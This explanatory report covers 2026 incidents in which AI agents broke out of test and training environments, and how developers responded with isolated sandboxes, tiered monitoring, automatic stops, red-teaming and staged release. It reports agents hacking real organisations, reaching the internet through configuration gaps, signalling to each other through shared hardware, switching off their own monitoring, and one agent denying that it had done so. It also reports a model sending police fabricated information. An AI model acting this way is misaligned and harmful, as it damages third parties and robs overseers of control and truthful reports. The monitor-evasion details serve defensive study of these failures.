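Anthropic's tests of its monitors are also a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's confidence in reading a model's reasoning. A new Anthropic monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also treated the model's claims that it was in a simulation as true. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

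Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring and set requirements outside testers must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. It has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

### A shared supplier

On 5 August, Meta confirmed a similar case, in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside company during a capture-the-flag test. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that the model also changed the company's internal systems. Meta attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement reproduced in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). On 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta asking how it isolates models and detects unusual behaviour,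 and who may authorise a test with reduced safeguards. Hiring an outside tester does not resolve these questions, because the developer still decides to hand over the model with reduced safeguards.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The OpenAI case at Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face breach.

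Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one scenario, in which a model plays a dishonest employee trying to get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked that no real company used it, but they overlooked a little-known website with a matching address. The models received the target's internal addresses, and most kept to them. A few attacked the real website, which was poorly protected.

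Irregular's account is only partly consistent with Anthropic's. The matching name explains the Opus 4.7 case, but Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios. In all three, internet access was on when it should have been off, a problem that went beyond one badly chosen name. Irregular also said that all the later disclosures concerned the same issue, but that statement does not cover a case Google disclosed after Irregular's account appeared.

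Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the true rate for a faulty scenario were one in 20,000, a developer that ran it 5,000 times would have a 22% chance of at least one incident. If three developers each did so, there would be a 53% chance that at least one of them had an incident. Someone who read 1,000 of one developer's 5,000 transcripts at random would have only a 20% chance of seeing any given incident.

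Ordinary security software does not help much in these tests, because it flags attacks and the model is supposed to attack. The software would have to distinguish an attack on the simulated target from an attack on a real one. Irregular also usually does its work in 48 to 72 hours, while the developer prepares a release. That leaves little time to check the setup or read logs, although checking in advance whether a machine can reach the internet should not take long.

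A specialist firm can build harder and more varied tests than most developers could alone, and an outsider has less reason to make the model look good. But developers who use the same supplier also share its mistakes, an example of common-cause failure. Developers that thought they had independent tests were partly relying on one company's setup. Once Anthropic had found its own case, the shared supplier also made the others easier to find, because Irregular could look for the same fault in the tests it had run for other customers.

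Irregular has disabled the scenario and expanded human review of its tests. According to one person who spoke to Semafor, it has also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Replacing Irregular would not remove the wider risk. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) points out that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face breach or in an incident during another company's test of Kimi, a Chinese model.

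### The run that did not stop

OpenAI's environment failed again on 20 September, this time during training. An agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of web pages. When its searches returned nothing useful, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This was the first breakout of its kind at OpenAI since July. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the improvements OpenAI had made since then were not enough.

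Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring was running this time and detected the incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות* reports that the mechanism did not work as required and engineers had to stop the run by hand. They did so about two and a half hours later, five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI had set for its most severe alerts.

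The known harm was slight, since the agent had only sent questions to a chatbot. The incident was serious because it contradicted OpenAI's safety case, the documented argument that the training run was safe. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company as saying the case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second held for this agent but not for every other, because OpenAI then found further cases that its monitoring had rated less severely than it should have. Some alerts were also misleading because they recorded an attempt to reach the outside as a failure if the agent did not get the information it requested, even though its requests had left the environment.

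OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It added two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of access, and decided not to train that model further. Business Standard reported in October that training had resumed with no internet access.

Just before the pause, OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer in which agents collecting information from US government websites went beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes agents that found access keys for Department of Education data and agents that reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The agents do not appear to have obtained anything confidential. Transluce, which evaluates AI models, also reported an unsuccessful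 attempt to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened some private files. Australian authorities said the agent did not reach individuals' personal data. OpenAI found the incident 54 days later and told the Australian government 30 days after that. The company has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that bypassed controls or had other unwanted effects, and its review will take several months.

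### Tests with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested models with internet access switched on. In 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. The testers had chosen to allow internet access, so no boundary failed, and the models could tell what to leave alone only from the limits of the task.

AISI's rate is far higher than the one in Anthropic's first review, which found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, but the two are not directly comparable. AISI counted unsanctioned actions, whereas Anthropic looked for break-ins at real organisations, and many of the runs it reviewed may never have had a working connection. The AISI result still suggests that unsanctioned behaviour may be fairly common when a model has the opportunity, even if serious break-ins are rare.

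There are good reasons to give a model internet access in some tests. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less dangerous than it is. Testers who open a connection on purpose also know they have to watch it. In Anthropic's cases, nobody was watching the connection because everybody thought it was closed.

### Causes and missing evidence

The incidents had different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

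| Cause | Cases | What went wrong | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration error | Anthropic's four cases; Meta's case | An internet connection was open by mistake | Checking every route out before the test |
| Software flaw | Hugging Face breach | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a service they needed | A second barrier that did not depend on that service |
| Failure of response | Hugging Face breach; 20 September | Staff missed the meaning of early signs; a run continued after an alert | Clear authority to stop a run, and regular tests of the automatic stop |

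The gap that the agent found on 20 September is harder to classify. OpenAI tightened the rules on which outside requests it allowed, which suggests a configuration error. But this agent had to look for an open connection, while Anthropic's models had one from the start. OpenAI also delayed stopping the run, a separate failure that closing the gap would not have fixed.

These incidents cannot show how often test environments fail, because the public knows only about cases that someone detected and disclosed. Anthropic missed one on its first search, and the organisations it contacted in July had not noticed theirs. A developer that reports no incidents may have better environments or may not have looked. Anthropic and OpenAI appear often in the record partly because they searched and published what they found.

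They also provide little evidence of how the same models behave for ordinary customers, who use them with more safeguards and do not usually ask them to attack anything. They do not establish why the models acted as they did. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training of Mythos 5 and did not find one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

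## Building and checking an isolated test environment

OpenAI used the pause after its September breakout to strengthen the environment in which it trains and tests its most capable models. It restarted training on 1 October 2026 and described the new environment on 23 October. The environment is a good example because OpenAI explained how its parts fit together and had its own models attack them.

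In July, OpenAI wrote that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. A barrier that only prevents accidents won't hold such a model. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes the standard OpenAI has since adopted, that the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

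### Deciding what the task needs

The developer starts by listing what the model needs for its task. Suppose Heron, the imagined model from earlier, is learning to answer research questions by searching the web and running small programs. It needs a search tool, a browser, somewhere to run code and perhaps a dozen software packages. It does not need live websites, an email account or messages from other agents. The developer can then block everything that isn't on the list by default. This is safer than blocking only a list of forbidden things, because Heron could find something that nobody had thought to forbid.

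The developer then removes every connection that is not on the list, and can often replace a connection with a copy of what it provides. For example, the developer can copy Heron's dozen approved software packages into the environment before the run starts, instead of connecting to a shared service for installing software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through such a service. OpenAI has removed shared services that it considered potentially vulnerable.

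OpenAI also replaced the live web with a stored one, which it calls an offline world. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet*, this contains a search index, copies of web pages and a message board. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents keep their browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but can communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still run online.

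A copy of a website protects outsiders only if the model cannot reach the original. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Either the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form. If the test environment had been disconnected from the internet, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

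OpenAI regards complete isolation as unfeasible because some monitoring and testing need outside connections, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports. According to Business Standard, after the Hugging Face breach OpenAI kept connections for metrics, which track how a run is going; logging, which records what happened; and authentication, which checks the identity of people and programs. So "no internet access" means that the models aren't allowed to reach the internet, but some of the software around them still has outside connections. A model that takes over one of those programs may be able to use its connection.

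### Privileges and virtual machines

Next the developer limits what Heron can do inside the environment. Heron's code might run under an account that can read the files for its task and write to one folder. The account has no administrator rights, no passwords for cloud services and no permission to start other agents. OpenAI says it has reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it isn't using them. If Heron takes over a program, it gains only that program's permissions.

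The code runs inside restricted containers and lightweight virtual machines, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. Containers separate programs from one another, but the programs all share the kernel, the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program out. A virtual machine has its own kernel. If Heron took control of that kernel, it would still have to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to escape. The lightweight kind, called a microVM, leaves out most of the devices that a full virtual machine simulates, so it starts faster and has less code that could contain a flaw.

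OpenAI applies the same isolation to software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. For example, a scoring program may have to open a file that Heron wrote. If the file exploits a bug in the scoring program, Heron can run its own code wherever that program runs.

*Guillotine* (2025), a paper on hypervisors designed to isolate AI models, argues that training models not to attack their surroundings cannot replace sandboxing, because a model can appear to comply during training and behave differently later. It recommends sandboxing as a supplement to alignment whenever the model runs. The case for sandboxing is at least as strong during training, when the developer is still shaping the model's behaviour.

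### Closing the network

If Heron escapes from its virtual machine, it reaches a server in a large cluster, and the network has to stop it from going further. The developer divides the cluster into segments and filters the traffic between them so that each program can reach only the addresses it needs. OpenAI requires that compromising one workload or supporting service not be enough to reach the internet or its other internal networks.

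Suppose Heron takes over the program that sends out its logs. The filter lets this program contact only one machine, the log store. The log store can receive data but can't open connections to the internet, so Heron would need a second flaw, in the log store or the filter, to get further. If the log store could contact any address, one flaw would be enough.

A correct design does not help if someone configures it wrongly. OpenAI blames a misconfiguration for its case at Irregular, and a wrong setting in a supporting service also caused the gap in September. A developer can catch many such errors with an automatic check that tries to reach the outside from every machine before a run and stops the run from starting if any attempt succeeds. The check should cover supporting services as well as the sandboxes, and should be repeated after every change.

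### Watching activity and stopping the run

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages because checking everything thoroughly would cost too much. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

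OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of monitoring flagging a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a run could continue for an hour even if everyone met their targets. An agent taking one action every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. People are too slow to be the main protection against a fast agent, so the run needs an automatic stop.

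In September the alert came well within the target, but the automatic stop failed. OpenAI improved its stopping mechanisms during the pause that followed, according to *OpenAI ha deciso di addestrare i modelli di frontiera senza Internet* (2026). The best evidence that they now work would be regular drills in which staff trigger a harmless violation and measure how long the run continues.

Agents must also be unable to tamper with their monitoring. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that in early October two OpenAI agents weakened theirs during internal programming tasks. One, running GPT-6.1 Sol, switched off alerts to the security team. Another, running GPT-6 Astra, removed its own monitoring module and then denied doing so. OpenAI found that both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but had taken ordinary programming instructions as permission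 to weaken them. Both had permission to edit files that they should only have been able to read, or not see at all, so they didn't need to exploit an unknown software flaw.

### What the red team found

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. OpenAI used groups of agents for this, running its most cyber-capable models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber. The agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure, so a successful attack would not endanger the real one.

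The agents tried to reach the live internet, cross the boundaries of their isolated environments, and communicate with other agents outside approved channels. OpenAI gave them source code and configuration details, which made the test harder for the defences than if the agents had needed to discover the layout themselves. Together the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens.

They found several kinds of weakness:

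- Software flaws that nobody had known about, and settings that were wrong.
- Ways to escape from a microVM by combining several flaws.
- Ways to move from one internal system to another.
- Limited routes to the internet through services that still had outside connections.
- Hidden channels between agents in separate virtual machines on the same server, using hardware that the machines shared.

The fourth finding, and the most important for the design, is that the agents discovered vulnerabilities in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for metrics, logging or authentication. Each service had a legitimate purpose, but nearly all could have become a way out of the environment. OpenAI says it has since installed patches, tightened the network restrictions and told the vendors.

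Cutting the network does not fully separate two agents, because they can still communicate through hidden channels. In one experiment, two agents exchanged a secret with no network connection and no shared file. OpenAI says most such channels are slow and hard to use, and it has added checks for agents that try to coordinate. A slow channel would be useless for copying out a model's weights, but it could carry a password or a short instruction. If two agents must not communicate at all, the safest choice is to run them on different physical servers, although this uses the hardware less efficiently.

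ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary that the agents "found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity". The agents did find routes, but OpenAI says none was both easy to exploit and possible to hide from its monitors. Future models may find the difficult routes easy, and OpenAI expects them to find weaknesses that are unknown now. If agents use a route that the monitors can detect, somebody or something must still stop the run in time.

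The claim also depends on the monitors being as good as OpenAI believes. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Diario TI notes that the two organisations have not verified this. Public records of software fixes confirm some of OpenAI's account of its own exercise. They can't show how well the whole environment works, and no independent auditor has examined all of it.

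The agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the exercise went on, perhaps because the defences had improved or because these models had found all they could. Testing with a different attacker, such as a human team or another company's model, would help to distinguish the two explanations. The exercise also relied on the agents to report what they discovered, and the October incidents are a reason to check those reports against independent logs.

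Despite these limits, the exercise found weaknesses that ordinary checks had missed, and OpenAI fixed them before restarting its training. The company has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming and now requires a large red-team exercise as part of the safety case for frontier training.

Other organisations benefit too, because OpenAI's environment is partly built from software that many companies use. OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and to several open-source projects for isolating programs. It also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression library that is part of widely used web software. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the error in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released corrected versions on 21 October.

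### What it cost

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October. It had earlier paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The two pauses total 25 days, but they did not cover the same work.

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which made sense because it needed that research to judge whether the rest could restart.

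Monitoring creates a continuing demand for computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the inference it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, monitoring the output of 1,000 accelerators would take about 200 more. For Astra, OpenAI has extended monitoring from reinforcement learning and tests to every use that involves tools.

Red-teaming seems cheap by comparison. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million, compared with the hundreds of millions needed to develop a leading model. The engineers' time and the delay to research are larger burdens.

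### Anthropic's restrictions

On 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI described its environment, Anthropic announced that it had cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It had already done so for some, and extended the restriction to the rest after a review found that Claude models had misused real websites, including government ones, in tests unrelated to hacking. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation.

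Anthropic judged the practical impact of these cases to be minimal, but it was slow to find some of them. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police made-up information about an unsolved murder. The police system flagged the message as spam. Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
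|---|---|---|
| Announced | 23 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
| Work cut off from the live internet | Frontier training and most evaluation | All internal evaluations |
| What replaces it | A stored web with its own search index | Some tests moved offline, others dropped |
| When access may return | When better safeguards justify it, with no criteria given | When Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable |

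Neither company has set a measurable condition for reconnecting its models, so each can decide when its safeguards are good enough. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports one relevant test, in which Anthropic's new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe behaviour stopped all the cases in the company's report. The test is necessary, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so it shows little about how the tools would handle a new kind of behaviour.

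Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that it found had rewarded models for getting around the restrictions on their tools. Such rewards can undermine even strong barriers, because they train models to evade them. The company also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation and more frequent monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

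### The dispute over air gaps

After each incident, members of the public asked why the companies did not unplug their models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that separating AI data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them, "in Iowa or anywhere else in the world". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he also doubted the added security would justify the burden on a company acting alone. In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that training requires many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments.

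These drawbacks are real, and ignoring them can delay any improvement. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting models that companies use internally, warns that proposals lead to inertia when they don't consider the people who have to live with them.

But Adler's objection applies to a complete air gap, and OpenAI did not build one. Its models can access only the stored web, but its researchers still run experiments remotely and did not have to move to Iowa. Even a complete air gap might not require them to move, because the draft SL5 standard lets an isolated network include a distant office that meets the same physical requirements. Such an office would be expensive, but the laboratory would not have to pay to relocate.

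The case for complete disconnection is that the models needed a physical link to the outside to get out, whether they exploited a supporting service or found a connection left open by mistake. OpenAI's red team then found weaknesses in almost every service that the company had decided to keep. The connections that let researchers work from outside the data centre are the weakest part of the design.

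The two sides are easier to reconcile if a developer treats testing and training differently. A dangerous capability test with the safeguards switched off may last three days and need only a few people. Keeping two of them on site throughout would take 144 hours of work, which any frontier developer could staff. Training lasts for months and involves far more people, so OpenAI's compromise is more reasonable there, as long as the monitoring and the automatic stop work. Adler's point about acting alone is also weaker now, because Anthropic and OpenAI adopted similar restrictions within two weeks of each other. But both did so voluntarily, and a competitor can still avoid the expense by keeping its models online.

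### Whether results carry over to real use

A stored copy of the web gives every model the same pages, so a developer can compare their scores and repeat a test exactly. On the live web, a page may change between two runs, and a difference in scores may come from that change rather than from the models.

Stored web pages also omit some features of live sites, such as logins, changing prices, blocks on automated visitors and, sometimes, new text written to mislead an AI agent. A model may therefore do better or worse on stored pages than on live ones. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, wants tests to be as close as possible to the real threat, with controlled internet access for certain models. Irregular has an interest in seeing realistic testing continue, because it sells such tests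 and some of the incidents happened in its environments. His argument is still sound, because real attackers are online.

Good behaviour in the offline world is also weak evidence of how a model will behave online. If Heron learns that nothing it does to a website has consequences, it might treat a real site just as carelessly. It might also recognise the stored web and behave better there because it expects to be watched. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems while writing that they were simulated, which gives some reason for concern.

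Gaps in the stored web pages can encourage a model to break out, as they did in September. A developer can make this less likely by checking that the pages contain what each task requires, and by rewarding the model for honestly reporting that it could not find an answer.

A developer could measure the difference by running the same harmless tasks on stored and live pages. Suppose Heron completes 80 of 100 tasks on stored pages and 60 on live ones. The offline scores would then overstate how useful Heron is, and the developer could examine the 20 extra failures to find out why. The live runs should use a short list of permitted sites whose owners have agreed to take part, with full safeguards and someone watching. The comparison would not measure how dangerous Heron is with the safeguards off, because nobody should run that test on other people's computers. To measure that, the developer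 needs a better simulation, with invented companies whose systems respond as real ones would.

### A checklist

A developer, partner or auditor who has to judge an isolated environment can ask for evidence on these points.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | OpenAI's experience in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does every remaining connection have a stated purpose? | A complete list, with an owner for each connection | It kept links for metrics, logging and authentication |
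| Has anyone tested that the model is cut off? | Failed attempts to get out from every machine, repeated after each change | A wrong setting went unnoticed until an agent used it in September |
| Would one fault be enough to get out? | Two barriers that do not depend on the same software or service | Its rules now forbid this, and it added two independent blocks after September |
| Can agents affect each other? | Approved channels only, and separate servers where isolation matters most | Red-team agents exchanged secrets through shared hardware |
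| Can an agent change its own monitoring? | Monitoring files and settings that agents have no permission to edit | Two agents weakened their monitoring in October |
| How quickly does a run stop? | Times from recent drills, measured from the violation to the stop | The automatic stop failed in September, and the run lasted about two and a half hours more |
| Has a well-informed attacker tried to break out? | Results from attackers with the code and configuration, including some from outside the company | Its own models found weaknesses in almost every connected service |
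| Has an outsider confirmed the repairs? | A report by someone who repeated the original attacks | METR and Redwood Research have not verified its fixes |
| Can the model fail honestly? | Tasks that the stored material can answer, and no reward for evading limits | The September agent looked for a way out after its search failed |
| Do the results hold outside the environment? | The same harmless tasks run on stored and live pages | It considers the stored web sufficient for most evaluation |

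## Releasing a model in stages

After testing a model in isolation, a developer still has to connect it to outside systems and give users access before it is of much use. In a staged release, the developer does this in steps, with a review before each one. The developer can learn from each group of users before admitting the next, and early mistakes affect fewer people.

### From isolation to trust

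In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages in a model's life. During research, the model trains and works in sandboxes. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, people and organisations outside the company use it.

OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During training, when it knows least about how a model behaves, it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Later the model needs connections that a sandbox would block, and the company depends more on alignment and system-level controls, which are restrictions in the software around the model.

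Suppose Heron, the imagined model from earlier, has to fix a fault in a payroll program. During research, it works on a copy of the program with invented employees, so a wrong command damages only the copy. Once staff use Heron, it works on the real program and may have to read real salaries to find the fault. The developer can block messages to outside addresses, record what Heron reads and require a person to approve its changes, but some of the protection now depends on Heron behaving as intended.

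OpenAI has also improved its means of stopping a model. IT之家 reports that a system called Control Room can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take three more actions in that time, compared with 900 in the two and a half hours that the September run continued. A person or monitor still has to give the order.

External deployment leaves some risks to alignment, as with OpenAI's programming agent Codex, which runs commands on the user's own computer. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the default settings let Codex change files in the project folder and read widely elsewhere, but block network access. The network block prevents Codex from uploading private files, but also from downloading software it may need. Codex could still alter a program in the project folder that the user's editor later runs outside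 the sandbox. OpenAI relies on training and alignment to prevent this.

### Evidence for each step

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the safety review before each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. A developer that wanted smaller stages could ask for the following evidence.

| Step | Main new risk | Evidence that should open it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | The model damages company systems or leaks data | Tests of whether it evades restrictions or exceeds its permissions, and drills showing that monitors catch violations |
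| Government testing | A version with reduced safeguards escapes or is stolen | Checks that the test site is isolated, and a list of who may handle the model |
| Selected partners | A partner misuses the model or loses control of an account | Measurements of its dangerous abilities, checks on each partner, and a tested way to cut off access |
| Vetted customers | Many more people can misuse it, some under false identities | Records of how partners used it, and results of attempts to get round the safeguards |
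| The public | Misuse on a large scale | Few successful attempts to get round the safeguards, quick detection of those that succeed, and time for defenders to repair flaws |

The order can vary. Government testers might receive a model before most of the developer's staff do, for example.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence about a model's behaviour. The company gives models fixed tasks designed to provoke known faults, such as evading a restriction or hiding an obstacle from the user. It also observes models in training and in real use, and uses AI agents to try to provoke bad behaviour.

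A model may notice that it is in a test and act differently. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The tests can therefore help a developer choose the safer of two models, but they predict less reliably how often a model will misbehave. If Heron ignored two of 100 warnings in a test, its developer could not assume that it would ignore 2% of them in real use.

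Outsiders can check some of this evidence. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions:

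- Training did not reward it.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are the right things to ask about, but the third claim can't support the decision to let staff use a model, because it can only be tested once they have started using it. Four months is also long compared with OpenAI's release schedule. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days apart, so an assessment that takes four months will often describe a model the company has already replaced.

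Critics think the assessors will see too little. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics have a good point. OpenAI's own staff saw agents exchanging messages before the Hugging Face breach, and an assessor who could not read what employees wrote to one another might never have learned of it.

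Staff use deserves more outside attention than it gets, because a company may limit its most capable models to staff for months. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) describes a report, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees of both companies had clashed with executives over unreleased models far more powerful than any public one. The sources are anonymous and the public can't examine the models, so the report is stronger evidence that employees and executives disagreed than that the models are dangerous.

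*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a short fingerprint of a new model's exact weights with an auditor. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some faults appear only over long tasks or when many agents work together. An auditor could waive it in an emergency. Ten days is short, but longer than the two or three that Irregular usually had to test a model before release. A fixed wait removes the advantage of rushing tests, though it doesn't guarantee that the tests are good.

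InfoCom reported in December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed requiring every AI company to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass agreed capability limits. At the first limit, companies would have to prove that people can still monitor the models. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. Perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

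### Government testing

In the United States, most government testing before release goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed too. By then, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

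The developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, which CAISI can test in classified environments. These tests need the same strict isolation as the developers' own tests.

Outside testers can find faults that the developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI had early access, but it tested the security of the released version, so a review before release is a poor substitute for continued testing.

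On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second route for models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and the developer and government can choose those partners together.

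BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Even 30 days can be longer than a developer takes to start releasing a model it suspects is dangerous. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after it first suspected that the model had critical cyber abilities. It had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

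Under the order, the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider able to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers for money, check the evaluations while the agencies keep the final decision. This would take time, but many of the people who could do it already work with the NSA and have secure buildings. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the day after the order, instead calls for CAISI to become the main federal body for frontier AI safety.

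### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order for voluntary reviews, the administration used a compulsory power. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

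Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

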